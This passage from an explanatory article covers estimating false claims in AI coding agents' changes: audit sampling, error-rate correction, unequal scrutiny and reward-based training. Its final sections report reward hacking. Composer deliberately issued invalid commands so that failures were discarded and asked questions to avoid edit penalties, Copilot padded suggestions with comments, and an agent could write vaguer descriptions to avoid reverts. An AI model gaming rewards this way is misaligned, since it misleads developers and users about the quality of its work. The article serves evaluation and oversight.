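Suppose a project has merged 1,000 changes and reverted 29 of them. Auditors check all 29 and find that 20 came with false claims, but that doesn't show how many of the other 971 did too.

They therefore draw 200 of the other 971 changes at random and find 16 false claims, or 8%. Scaling up gives:

false claims without a revert ≈ 971 × 16/200 ≈ 78

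all false claims ≈ 20 + 78 = 98

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × 971 × √(0.08 × 0.92/200) × √(1 − 200/971) ≈ 33

The last square root narrows the margin because the auditors have checked about a fifth of the group. The 95% interval runs from about 65 to 130 false claims. Reverts therefore exposed about 20% of these, with a range of 15% to 31%.

Halving the margin would take almost 500 audits of unreverted changes. Auditors must choose these changes at random, because picking ones that look suspicious will inflate the rate of false claims in the sample and therefore the estimate for all unreverted changes.

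Auditors' mistakes also affect the estimate. Nearly all of the 971 claims are true, so wrongly calling 3% of the true ones false would add about 27 to the estimated number of false claims. A second person should confirm every claim marked false, preferably by running a case that shows the fault. False claims that the auditors miss lower the estimate, and nobody would notice them.

A single random sample of 229 changes from the whole project would give almost the same margin of error for the total, but it would contain only about seven reverts, too few to estimate how often a revert means that the claim was false.

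An LLM judge can slightly reduce the number of audits needed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method in which the judge labels every change and people label a sample. The estimate adjusts the people's result by the difference between the judge's verdicts on the sample and its verdicts on all the changes. In Li's comparisons of two agent versions, with 80 audited tasks, the method narrowed the average interval only from 14.9 to 14.2 percentage points.

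### Correcting for a proxy's known errors

A project that can't afford an audit might borrow error rates from one that can. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which comes from medical testing. Applied to code, the observed rate of bad outcomes has two parts, the false claims that the outcome catches and the true claims that it wrongly flags:

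observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate of false claims gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 2.9% of changes reverted and a sensitivity of 20%, the answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Calculation | Estimated share of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.019 / 0.19 | 10% |
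| 98% | 0.009 / 0.18 | 5% |
| 97% | −0.001 / 0.17 | −0.6% |

Lowering specificity by one percentage point, to 98%, halves the result. At 98%, reverts of changes with true claims would account for about 1.9 of the 2.9 points, leaving only about 1 point for changes with false claims. The negative figure in the last row is impossible, so a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 20% can't both be right for this project.

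Few projects could measure specificity that precisely. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. It lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty arises because specificity was measured on only 32 people, one of whom had a false positive.

The denominator is 0.19, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by about five. If the denominator were zero, the outcome would be equally common for true and false claims, and we couldn't use it to estimate how many were false. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to LLM judges, where the denominator can also be small.

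Error rates measured on one set of changes must also hold for the new changes they are applied to. Li measured each judge's errors on an older version of an agent and used them to correct that judge's verdicts on the next version. The correction made 59 of 60 comparisons between the two versions worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Each new agent version therefore needs its own audit.

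### When one group is watched more closely

Comparisons between AI and human code have a further problem, because people may look harder for faults in one than in the other. In this invented example, both groups make false claims equally often, but users and maintainers examine the AI changes more closely:

| | AI changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With false claims | 100 | 100 |
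| False claims that a later fix or revert exposes | 40 | 20 |
| True claims that a fix or revert wrongly flags | 9 | 9 |
| Flagged in total | 49 (4.9%) | 29 (2.9%) |

The odds ratio is 1.7 even though the groups are equally truthful, which is close to the 1.62 that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for verified fixes. Unequal detection alone could produce a ratio of that size, though their result may well reflect a real difference.

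Using one set of error rates for both groups makes the comparison worse. If the human sensitivity of 20% is used for both, the formula gives the correct 10% for people but about 20% for AI. The formula works only with each group's own error rates, in which case it gives 10% for both.

Scrutiny seems to vary, even between agents. Amplifying reports that in its sample of significant repositories, people reviewed 79.5% of Copilot's merged pull requests and 44.4% of Claude Code's in July and August 2026. The samples were small, so the exact gap is uncertain.

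Detection remains unequal when an LLM judge replaces human attention. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that all the judges it tested underestimated the correctness of human-written code, with a large effect. On the same issues, Li's judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. This may be because stronger agents' mistakes look more convincing.

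Researchers can reduce these differences by testing both groups' changes in the same way, tracking them for the same length of time and hiding each author's identity from the auditors. They should also audit each group separately. Even then, two audits like the one above could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more.

### What happens when a label becomes a reward

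A label that measures agents well can stop doing so once developers use it to train or rank those agents. Suppose a company rewards its agent for avoiding reverts, and reverts fall from 29 to 15 per 1,000 changes. If the company still uses the old error rates in the correction formula, the estimated rate of false claims falls from 10% to 2.6%.

But the agent may still be making 100 false claims, with maintainers now reverting 6 of those changes instead of 20, along with 9 changes whose claims were true. It could have learned to write vaguer descriptions or to prefer editing code that seldom runs. The revert count would be 15 whether the agent made fewer false claims or made ones that were less likely to be reverted, and only a new audit of unreverted changes would show which had happened.

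Two companies have described training coding models partly on how people respond to their code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how Cursor trains its Composer model with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards and can have an improved version ready about five hours later. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

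Composer also found two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, so that the failure wouldn't count. Cursor began counting these as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Left alone, this would have sharply reduced how often it edited anything, so Cursor changed the reward.

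GitHub had similar trouble with Copilot's code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a developer types. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot for the share of suggestions developers accepted, then realised that this could favour many short, simple ones. It added a measure of how many accepted characters stayed in the code, and that measure rose by 20% with the new model. An early version trained with reinforcement learning favoured longer suggestions and padded them with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary commentary.

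Both companies measured whether people kept the code, but neither reported whether the models' statements about their code became more accurate. Also, Cursor's users usually respond within an hour, which is too soon to expose a fault like the calendar's that appears only when the clocks change.

Tests can also fail as training rewards. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to rebuild deleted features, using the project's tests as the reward, and reports that such training can cause unexpected reward hacking.

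Audit results can remain a useful check if developers keep them out of training and draw a new sample for each version. Cursor noticed the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made any edit. A company that rewards low revert rates could similarly track how many tasks its agent declines and how many of its descriptions still contain a checkable claim.
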